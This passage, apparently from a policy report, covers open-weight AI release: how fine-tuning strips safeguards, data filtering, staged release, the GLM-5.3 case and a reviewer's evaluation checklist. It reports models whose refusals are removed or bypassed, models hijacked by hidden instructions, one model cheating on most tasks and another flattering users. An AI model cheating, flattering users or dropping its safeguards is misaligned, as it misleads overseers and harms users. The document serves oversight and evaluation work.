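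| Modules that the developer withholds | Missing from the published file | Still missing | Shown only in small models |

Open-weight release doesn't remove a host's safeguards for everyone. In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) puts the model's minimum hardware requirement at 217 GB, so many people will use it through a company that could add its own filters. Developers can make filtering easier by publishing a filter for others to attach, as Alibaba's Qwen team did with Qwen3Guard. Tse and colleagues think such add-ons help prevent accidents and deter unskilled attackers, even though anyone with the weights can switch them off.

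How long a safeguard built into a model's weights lasts depends on how much further training an attacker can afford. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically hope only to make removing them expensive.

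A claim that a safeguard resists tampering means little without an estimate of what it would cost to break. Suppose a safeguard survives $500 of further training but fails at $5,000. It stops most ordinary users until someone spends the $5,000 and posts the altered copy. After that, it stops hardly anyone. A reviewer should ask how much training the testers tried, how many methods they used, and whether the altered model was still useful. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual tests of durability can make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

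### Filtering the training data

Filtering training data removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject rather than recover hidden knowledge through further training. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences. They report that models trained on filtered data resist adversarial fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, and that filtering doesn't make them worse at unrelated tasks.

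In one of these studies, from 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. A full training run uses trillions of tokens, and GLM-5.3 has about a hundred times as many parameters as these models. The result is therefore good evidence about attackers with modest budgets, but much weaker evidence about a well-funded team working on a frontier model.

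The filtering in that study used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, where Wallace and colleagues found the filtering ineffective. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that these results may fit a pattern in which filtering out a whole field of science builds a durable safeguard, but filtering out a niche topic, or text that encourages a tendency such as toxicity, does not. This pattern is hard to check because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

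Cyberattacks are an awkward case for filtering because the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps a defender. A filter also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies later, for instance in a document.

A developer may not learn that its data filter failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to train the model again from scratch. Regulators who want this safeguard would therefore have to ask about its durability before training begins. If they first ask shortly before release, it is too late for the developer to filter the data without the expense of retraining.

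### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues' framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI adapts a general framework and takes two kinds of limit from it. "Red lines" are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines" are early warnings. Tse and colleagues want a wider margin of safety for open weights and judge its size along four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the developer considers | What changes when the weights are public |
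|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where and under what controls the model runs | It can run anywhere, with no common controls |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without safeguards | The best-resourced downloader sets the worst case |
| Societal resilience | How well society can prevent harm and recover from it | Defenders can use and adapt the model too |

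A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three factors exceeds what society can absorb. Publishing a model's weights raises all three, so Tse and colleagues want lower capability thresholds for open weights. They accept that defences built with open models could justify raising the threshold over time.

Resilience is the hardest dimension to apply. Tse and colleagues say the same capability can be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another, but published weights become available everywhere at once. A developer that considers only a country with well-defended hospitals and networks will underestimate the harm elsewhere.

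The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, including from versions that people may modify maliciously. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and follow the model's effects through whatever feedback it can get.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and by hosting platforms. The developer restricts or stages the release, for example by hosting the model while it evaluates whether to publish the weights.
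- **Red:** the model crosses a red line. The developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again.

If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, the developer can only help others to limit the harm.

The yellow zone works well for hosting but is unstable for open weights, because publishing the weights ends the restrictions that made the risk tolerable. On the framework's logic, a developer should fully release a yellow model only once it becomes green. That could happen if further tests show less danger than feared, if the developer changes the model itself, or if society's defences improve. Better filters on the hosted version wouldn't be enough.

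The framework is also somewhat unclear about how to combine a lower threshold with an adversarial fine-tuning test. Suppose a developer considers a hosted model too dangerous if it completes 60% of a set of attack tasks, and lowers the limit to 50% for open weights. Its new model completes 45% before fine-tuning and 58% after.

| Score used | Limit used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As released, 45% | Lower limit, 50% | Pass |
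| After fine-tuning, 58% | Ordinary limit, 60% | Pass |
| After fine-tuning, 58% | Lower limit, 50% | Fail |

Tse and colleagues apply the lower limit to capability "as released", but they also say developers should assess what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning. Doing both in full counts the effect of fine-tuning twice. Lowering the limit somewhat is still reasonable when the assessment includes fine-tuning, because publication also brings more attackers and ends monitoring. The developer should at least decide how to combine the lower limit with the fine-tuning assessment before it sees the scores.

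Tse and colleagues leave the risk of humans losing control of AI systems out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They plan to add it if such evidence appears. A developer that used only this framework would therefore miss one of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess.

### How other frameworks treat weights

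In 2023 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, published guidance on deploying foundation models. Its recommendations depend on the model's capability and release type, from closed development and research access to hosted and open access. For frontier models, the Partnership advised developers to begin with staged release and restricted access, and to consider open access once they had established confidence in their risk management. It thus asks for more evidence before open release, as Tse and colleagues do, but it does so by ordering the stages of release rather than lowering a capability threshold. In 2024 the Partnership added recommendations for companies that adapt, host and build on open models.

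The leading developers' own frameworks mostly handle weights differently. OpenAI, for example, used the same "High" threshold for gpt-oss as for its hosted models, but tested a fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss against it.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote their frameworks mainly for models they host. The 2025 versions of these frameworks and OpenAI's called for stronger protection of model weights against theft once a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. A developer can't protect weights from theft while offering them for download, so this requirement effectively limits open release, even though the frameworks list it under security. The limit has little practical effect on Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, but it matters for OpenAI and Google, which publish the weights of some of their models.

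In its 2025 framework, Meta used the same risk levels for open-weight and hosted release, and said it would not release a model it rated as high risk. Tse and colleagues cite that framework's successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. They also say nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Their own framework gives reasons for such thresholds and the direction they should move, but doesn't supply the numbers.

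### A staged release, step by step

| Stage | Who has the model | Evidence needed to enter the stage | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | A few approved organisations, in a controlled environment | Initial capability tests, and checks on the testers | All access |
| Hosted access | The public or paying customers | The testers' results, and safeguards that held under attack | All access |
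| Gated download | Approved recipients | Adversarial fine-tuning results, and checks on each recipient's security | Future downloads only |
| Publication | Anyone | Acceptable risk from modified versions, without relying on the host or the recipients | Almost nothing |

A developer can learn a lot from the hosted stage, but it should consider what the results mean for an open release. Suppose the host's filters stop 1,990 of 2,000 attempts to get help with cyberattacks. This is a good result for the hosted service but a warning about the open release, because it shows that people want to misuse the model and that the developer has been relying on filters that downloaders won't have. Seeing no attempts wouldn't prove much about the safety of an open release either, since serious attackers may be waiting for the weights.

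The gated stage needs almost as much evidence as publication. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the weights, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with ten recipients and 64% with 50. The developer should therefore finish its fine-tuning tests before sending out the first copy. It can then let outside researchers repeat those tests with their own methods during the gated stage.

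Gating a file is technically simple, but judging whether an applicant can keep it secure is difficult. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a third-party demonstration page on Hugging Face, requires organisations to apply and withholds the content until someone has reviewed the request by hand.

Every stage also needs a condition that would stop the release. If the developer will release the model on a fixed date regardless of what testers find, the stages only delay the release.

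### What happened with GLM-5.3

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks |
| 18 August | The weights were not yet on Hugging Face or the Chinese site ModelScope |
| 28 August | Z.AI published the weights on Hugging Face |
| 6 September | Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in the past month |

Z.AI delayed releasing the model's weights because the model had become unexpectedly good at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company was using the time to test the model and strengthen its controls, while selected security partners had access in controlled environments. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told The Standard that he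 knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

The outside record confirms the delay. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes looking for the weights on both download sites on 18 August without finding them.

The order of the stages is less clear. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted partners evaluated the model first, wider access and the API followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, written on the day of the announcement, says subscribers to Z.AI's coding plan could already use the model. Both accounts could be true if subscribers had a version with safeguards while partners tested the most sensitive functions, which Z.AI said it would reserve for verified users. In that case, the first two stages overlapped, and Z.AI could have made subscriber access depend on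 the partners' findings only if the partners had started before the announcement.

Z.AI's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the company added exercises in finding software flaws to the model's later training. The company expected some improvement, but the model also began to plan complete attacks. Z.AI's model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives similar scores.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
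|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |

Neither document reports what the security partners found, how often the safeguards failed, or what the model could do after adversarial fine-tuning. The documents show that Z.AI waited, but they don't explain why it decided that waiting was no longer necessary. In the terms of Z.AI's own framework, the model seems to have been yellow on 14 August and green on 28 August.

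The two weeks contained ten working days, half the number the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations. Z.AI may have started testing earlier. But it announced the approximate date in advance and kept to it, much as Moonshot did with K3, so the schedule alone doesn't show that the results could have stopped the release.

Anthropic's later tests give some reason to doubt the safeguards. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while the model still performed most ordinary tasks. GLM-5.3 also built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and favours controlled access, so an independent replication would be useful, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can attempt one.

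GLM-5.3 also shows how difficult worst-case testing is. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and all its gains came from further training. An adversarial fine-tuning test of GLM-5.2 would have had to raise its ExploitBench score from 24% to 54% to show what a team as capable as Z.AI could do with it. This is a reason for a wide margin of safety. It also suggests that publishing GLM-5.3 helped the best-resourced attackers less than it helped everyone else, because those attackers might have done the same training themselves.

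Z.AI kept one control over large hosts. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article about the licence, companies that sell access to the model must pass a Z.AI security review before any commercial use if they and their affiliates have annual revenue above $10 billion. Z.AI decides what the review covers. The requirement could lead the biggest cloud companies to add filters and monitoring, but it doesn't apply to smaller hosts or people who run the model privately. The requirement may also disqualify the model from the EU's open-source exemption, which doesn't allow extra conditions on particular commercial users.

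*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary limits with the more lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A host can keep this requirement for as long as the danger lasts, but a developer that intends to publish a model's weights has to decide when to drop it.

### Missing numbers, self-assessment and delay

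Frameworks like these rarely contain numerical thresholds, and critics can fairly object to that. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" across their four dimensions, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. How closely they advise examining a model also depends on whether it exceeds the closed frontier or only matches it, which can be unclear. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them, so a developer could argue for either level of scrutiny.

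Even GLM-5.3's 0.9-point lead on CyberGym is doubtful. Z.AI ran the 1,507 tasks once, and if the tasks are independent, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points.

Fixed numerical limits have drawbacks too. Developers can train towards a known test, and a score that indicated danger in one year may be a poor measure of it once models can use better tools. A reasonable compromise is for each developer to name its tests and limits before it evaluates each model, and to explain any later change. Outsiders could then check the release decision even if the framework stayed general.

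Self-assessment is a more serious weakness. Z.AI helped write the framework and is presented in it as an example of good practice, and Tse and colleagues thank Wagner, who had praised the release, for his feedback on the text. A company that earns money and reputation from a release shouldn't be the only judge of whether the evidence is sufficient. These ties don't make the framework wrong, and it asks more of Z.AI than Chinese law seems to. Even simple facts can be reported inconsistently. Z.AI's documentation describes 1,097 of the software flaws its models found as medium-to-high severity, whereas Axios, citing the company's disclosure site, reported over 1,000 as critical or high.

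Staged release also delays access for people who would use the model well. The developer's chosen partners get the model first, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software has to wait. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 immediately during the July attack only because the weights were already public.

For GLM-5.3, the wait was two weeks, which is small compared with the harm a mistaken release could do. It is less clear that the wait helped defenders much. Z.AI says its models found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, the oldest of them about 40 years old, and anyone with the weights can now search for the same flaws. A short delay helps only with flaws that maintainers can fix, and users can install fixes for, in that time. Z.AI could instead have waited until the most serious flaws were fixed, with a maximum waiting period so that one slow maintainer couldn't hold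 up the release indefinitely.

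## Checking whether developers supplied the evidence

Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing, but its documentation doesn't report what its security partners found. Evidence of this kind is often missing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, an American non-profit research institution, proposes four evaluation practices for open-weight models. It also reviews the evaluations of 37 families of these models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices, and most met none.

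### How much open-weight developers report

RAND's result means that at least 19 of the 37 families met none of the practices and at most 17 met some but not all. Developers created most existing tests for closed models, so Paskov and colleagues designed the practices for risks that those tests tend to miss. A reviewer can't assume that a developer has produced this kind of evidence. The 36 families that didn't meet every practice aren't necessarily dangerous, though, since a weak model can be harmless without any special evaluation.

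*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which shares an author with the RAND review, reports an earlier and more detailed survey. The researchers chose the most downloaded model or model family from each of the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads that had released a foundation model in 2025. They added six image and video models that other studies had linked to deepfakes, then searched the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safety measure.

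| Safety measure | Language model families that report it (of 10) | Image and video models that report it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer training data | 6 | 2 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tests of tampered versions | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and altered versions | 0 | 0 |

gpt-oss was the only family with tests of tampered versions. The figure for training data is generous, because a single sentence was enough to count and some developers described later safety training rather than filtering of the original data. Developers of image and video models reported even less, although modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

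### What a search of public documents can miss

The researchers warn that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. They give three possible explanations for the missing reports: developers don't use these measures, they use them without documenting them, or the methods are still too immature to use.

Reviewers can also check the wrong document. The only technical report available for any FLUX image model was newer than the study that had linked FLUX to deepfakes, so the survey used a report that might not describe the versions people had misused. The survey also excluded separate safety filters, such as IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard. That was reasonable for a study of protections that survive tampering, but a hospital choosing a model might well want to know that a filter is available.

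### Does the gap come from openness, size or country?

Developers of leading hosted models sometimes publish conclusions unfavourable to them, as Anthropic did about Claude Opus 4.6 and state weapons programmes. Z.AI's documents on GLM-5.3 contain no safeguard or fine-tuning results. The two companies differ in country and resources as well as in how they release models, so this comparison can't show what causes the difference in what they publish.

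In the survey of ten families, all five American companies reported something about safer training data, but only Alibaba did among the other five. A developer's country may therefore explain part of the difference in general disclosure, though ten families is a small sample. It doesn't explain the missing tampering tests, because four of the American companies (Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM) didn't report any either.

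Those four companies could easily have afforded the tests, so size isn't a good explanation. Smaller organisations can also document a good deal. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two open models from a project led by Swiss public universities and a supercomputing centre. An appendix covers manual tests before release in nine areas, including indiscriminate weapons, hacking, health advice and defamation. A reviewer would still need to check whether the testers used modified copies of the models.

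Tampering tests are most likely missing because developers have carried over methods that suit hosted models, which leave out what downloaders can do to the weights. Capability also matters. In 2025 Google reported that its proprietary models were approaching critical risk thresholds, and its open Gemma 3 family was much weaker, so Google had less reason to test it as thoroughly.

Independent tests show that whether a model is open-weight or hosted doesn't determine how well it behaves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes 17 benchmarks run by the safety company Gray Swan. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate. When attackers hid malicious instructions in material a model was processing, they compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's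 Gemini 4 Argon. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8% of a different set of tasks, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

These results help a company decide which model to run because they measure how a model behaves by default, but they don't show what an attacker could train it to do. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, but it also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

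### Government evaluations after release

Governments can produce some of the missing evidence themselves once the weights are public. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek in 2025, when people could already download the model, and found its refusals much easier to bypass than those of American models. The Manhattan Institute says independent testers have also found that Chinese open-weight models are easier to hijack than American ones, and that several write less secure code for some users than for others.

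The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 took place before the weights were public, so Moonshot could still have delayed their release in response to the findings.

The timing of these checks matters because developers cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports has more than 3 million downloads a month.

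A finding about published weights can still change what other people do. If a model is easy to hijack, companies can limit the data and tools they give it, and cloud companies and public buyers can drop it. Tse and colleagues also suggest that developers monitor altered versions on public sites, share early warnings, and watch for abuse of similar hosted models, which may indicate what people are doing with downloaded ones. These methods would find some types of misuse but not most individual cases.

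Dangerous copies of a model are hard to remove from repositories because Hugging Face and similar sites struggle to identify models that break their rules. With current methods, working out which models on such a site descend from which would take millions of pairwise comparisons. An evaluation that names a particular altered version is therefore more useful to a repository than a general warning about the original.

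Open weights let government testers fine-tune a model without asking the developer, so they could run the tampering tests that most developers haven't reported. The results would come too late for that release but could influence the next one, especially if the developer builds it on the same base model, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Private researchers may have a harder time, since some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection for good-faith safety research and even write terms that obstruct it.

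A formal evaluation is also stronger evidence than a striking demonstration. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused the request, but specialists would have to check whether the answer would help anyone.

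### Why model cards fail downstream users

Most companies that use an open-weight model will never see a government evaluation of it and will rely on its model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, but only 376 had safety-specific fields and 106 had an acceptable-use policy, which tells users what they may not do with the model.

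The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms a card contained. Cards from the same developer tended to resemble one another, and Meta and Google used more of these terms than Alibaba's Qwen team.

Counting terms is a crude way to measure evidence, because a card can mention biological weapons without reporting a test. Google's cards ranked well on this measure, but the survey of ten model families found no tampering test for Gemma 3. The researchers themselves criticize many cards for warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested it or when its safeguards fail.

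Their other main complaint is that model cards rarely disclose which other models influenced a model's training. Developers often train on text written by another model, or use another model's judgements to teach theirs what to refuse. Without this disclosure, a company that downloads the model can't tell where the model's refusals came from or whether it has inherited a fault.

The researchers propose a standard safety card that covers three subjects. The entries in the last column are invented.

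| Subject | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Heritage | "Trained on diverse data" | "Fine-tuned from Model A; Model B wrote 40% of the added examples" |
| Source of the safety training | "Aligned with human values" | "Learned refusals from Model B's answers; specialists reviewed those on weapons" |
| Safety evaluation | "May generate harmful content" | "Complied with 6% of 500 harmful requests, or 71% when users spread a request over several messages" |

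They would also standardise acceptable-use policies and write them into licences made for open-weight models. Of the 500 models, 61.4% use permissive software licences such as Apache 2.0, which give users broad rights that a separate policy can do little to restrict. American courts are generally sceptical of terms that users could reach only through a link. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it.

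Xu and colleagues partly solve this problem for Apertus by requiring users to accept a policy before they download the model. But Apertus is also released under Apache 2.0, so someone who accepts the policy can apparently pass the model on to people who have never seen the policy. A licence with its own safety restrictions would cover more of these later recipients, but it would no longer meet the usual definition of open source, which forbids limits on fields of use.

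The proposed card would help an honest company use a model safely. It would do much less against attackers, who can ignore a policy, or developers with something to hide. For example, a developer accused of copying a rival's model has a reason to leave the heritage section vague. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm how someone trained a model, but they still require far too much computation for large models.

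### A reviewer's checklist

For each test that a rule or the developer's own framework calls for, a reviewer can start by recording "no evidence found". The reviewer should change that entry only with grounds for one of three more specific conclusions.

| Conclusion | What would justify it | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | The developer confirms it, or its full test records contain no such test | The test itself, before release if possible |
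| Tested but not published | The developer shows the reviewer or an auditor dated results for this model | A public summary, with dangerous details removed |
| Tested inadequately | The method leaves out something that the release makes possible | A repeat of the weak part |

If the developer refuses to answer, the entry stays at "no evidence found". The reviewer can't claim that the developer skipped the test, but shouldn't count the test in favour of release either.

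Deciding whether a test was adequate takes more judgement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as necessary for assessing the worst case, but adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate that case rigorously. A reviewer should therefore name the weakness instead of just marking the test as a failure. These questions cover the most likely ones:

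1. **Did the developer test this exact model?** A result for a smaller model in the same family can be misleading. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and one without them grows with the model's size.
2. **Did the testers change the weights?** Tests that only ask questions show the least that a model can do. Tampering gives a better idea of the most.
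3. **How much would the same attack cost an outsider?** Research on defences often reports resistance to thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attacked such defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. One step can include many examples, so the reviewer should ask for a cost in money and time. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.
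4. **Which result did the decision depend on?** In its review of OpenAI's plans for gpt-oss, METR (2025) noticed that ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, was the only one of four biology tests on which the baseline had not been exceeded. It therefore asked for extra checks on that test.
5. **What happened to outside advice?** OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, which sounds mediocre. But METR believes that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones, so the reviewer should look at which recommendations a developer rejected as well as how many.

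Suppose the developer of Model B publishes a biology test of a fine-tuned copy, a cyber test of the released version only, and nothing about manipulation. The biology test passes the second question, so the reviewer can go on to the other four. The cyber test is inadequate for an open release because nobody changed the weights, though it might be enough for a hosted service without fine-tuning. For manipulation, the reviewer records "no evidence found". If the developer then produces dated results from before the release, the reviewer changes the entry to "tested but not published" and can ask the same five questions about those results.
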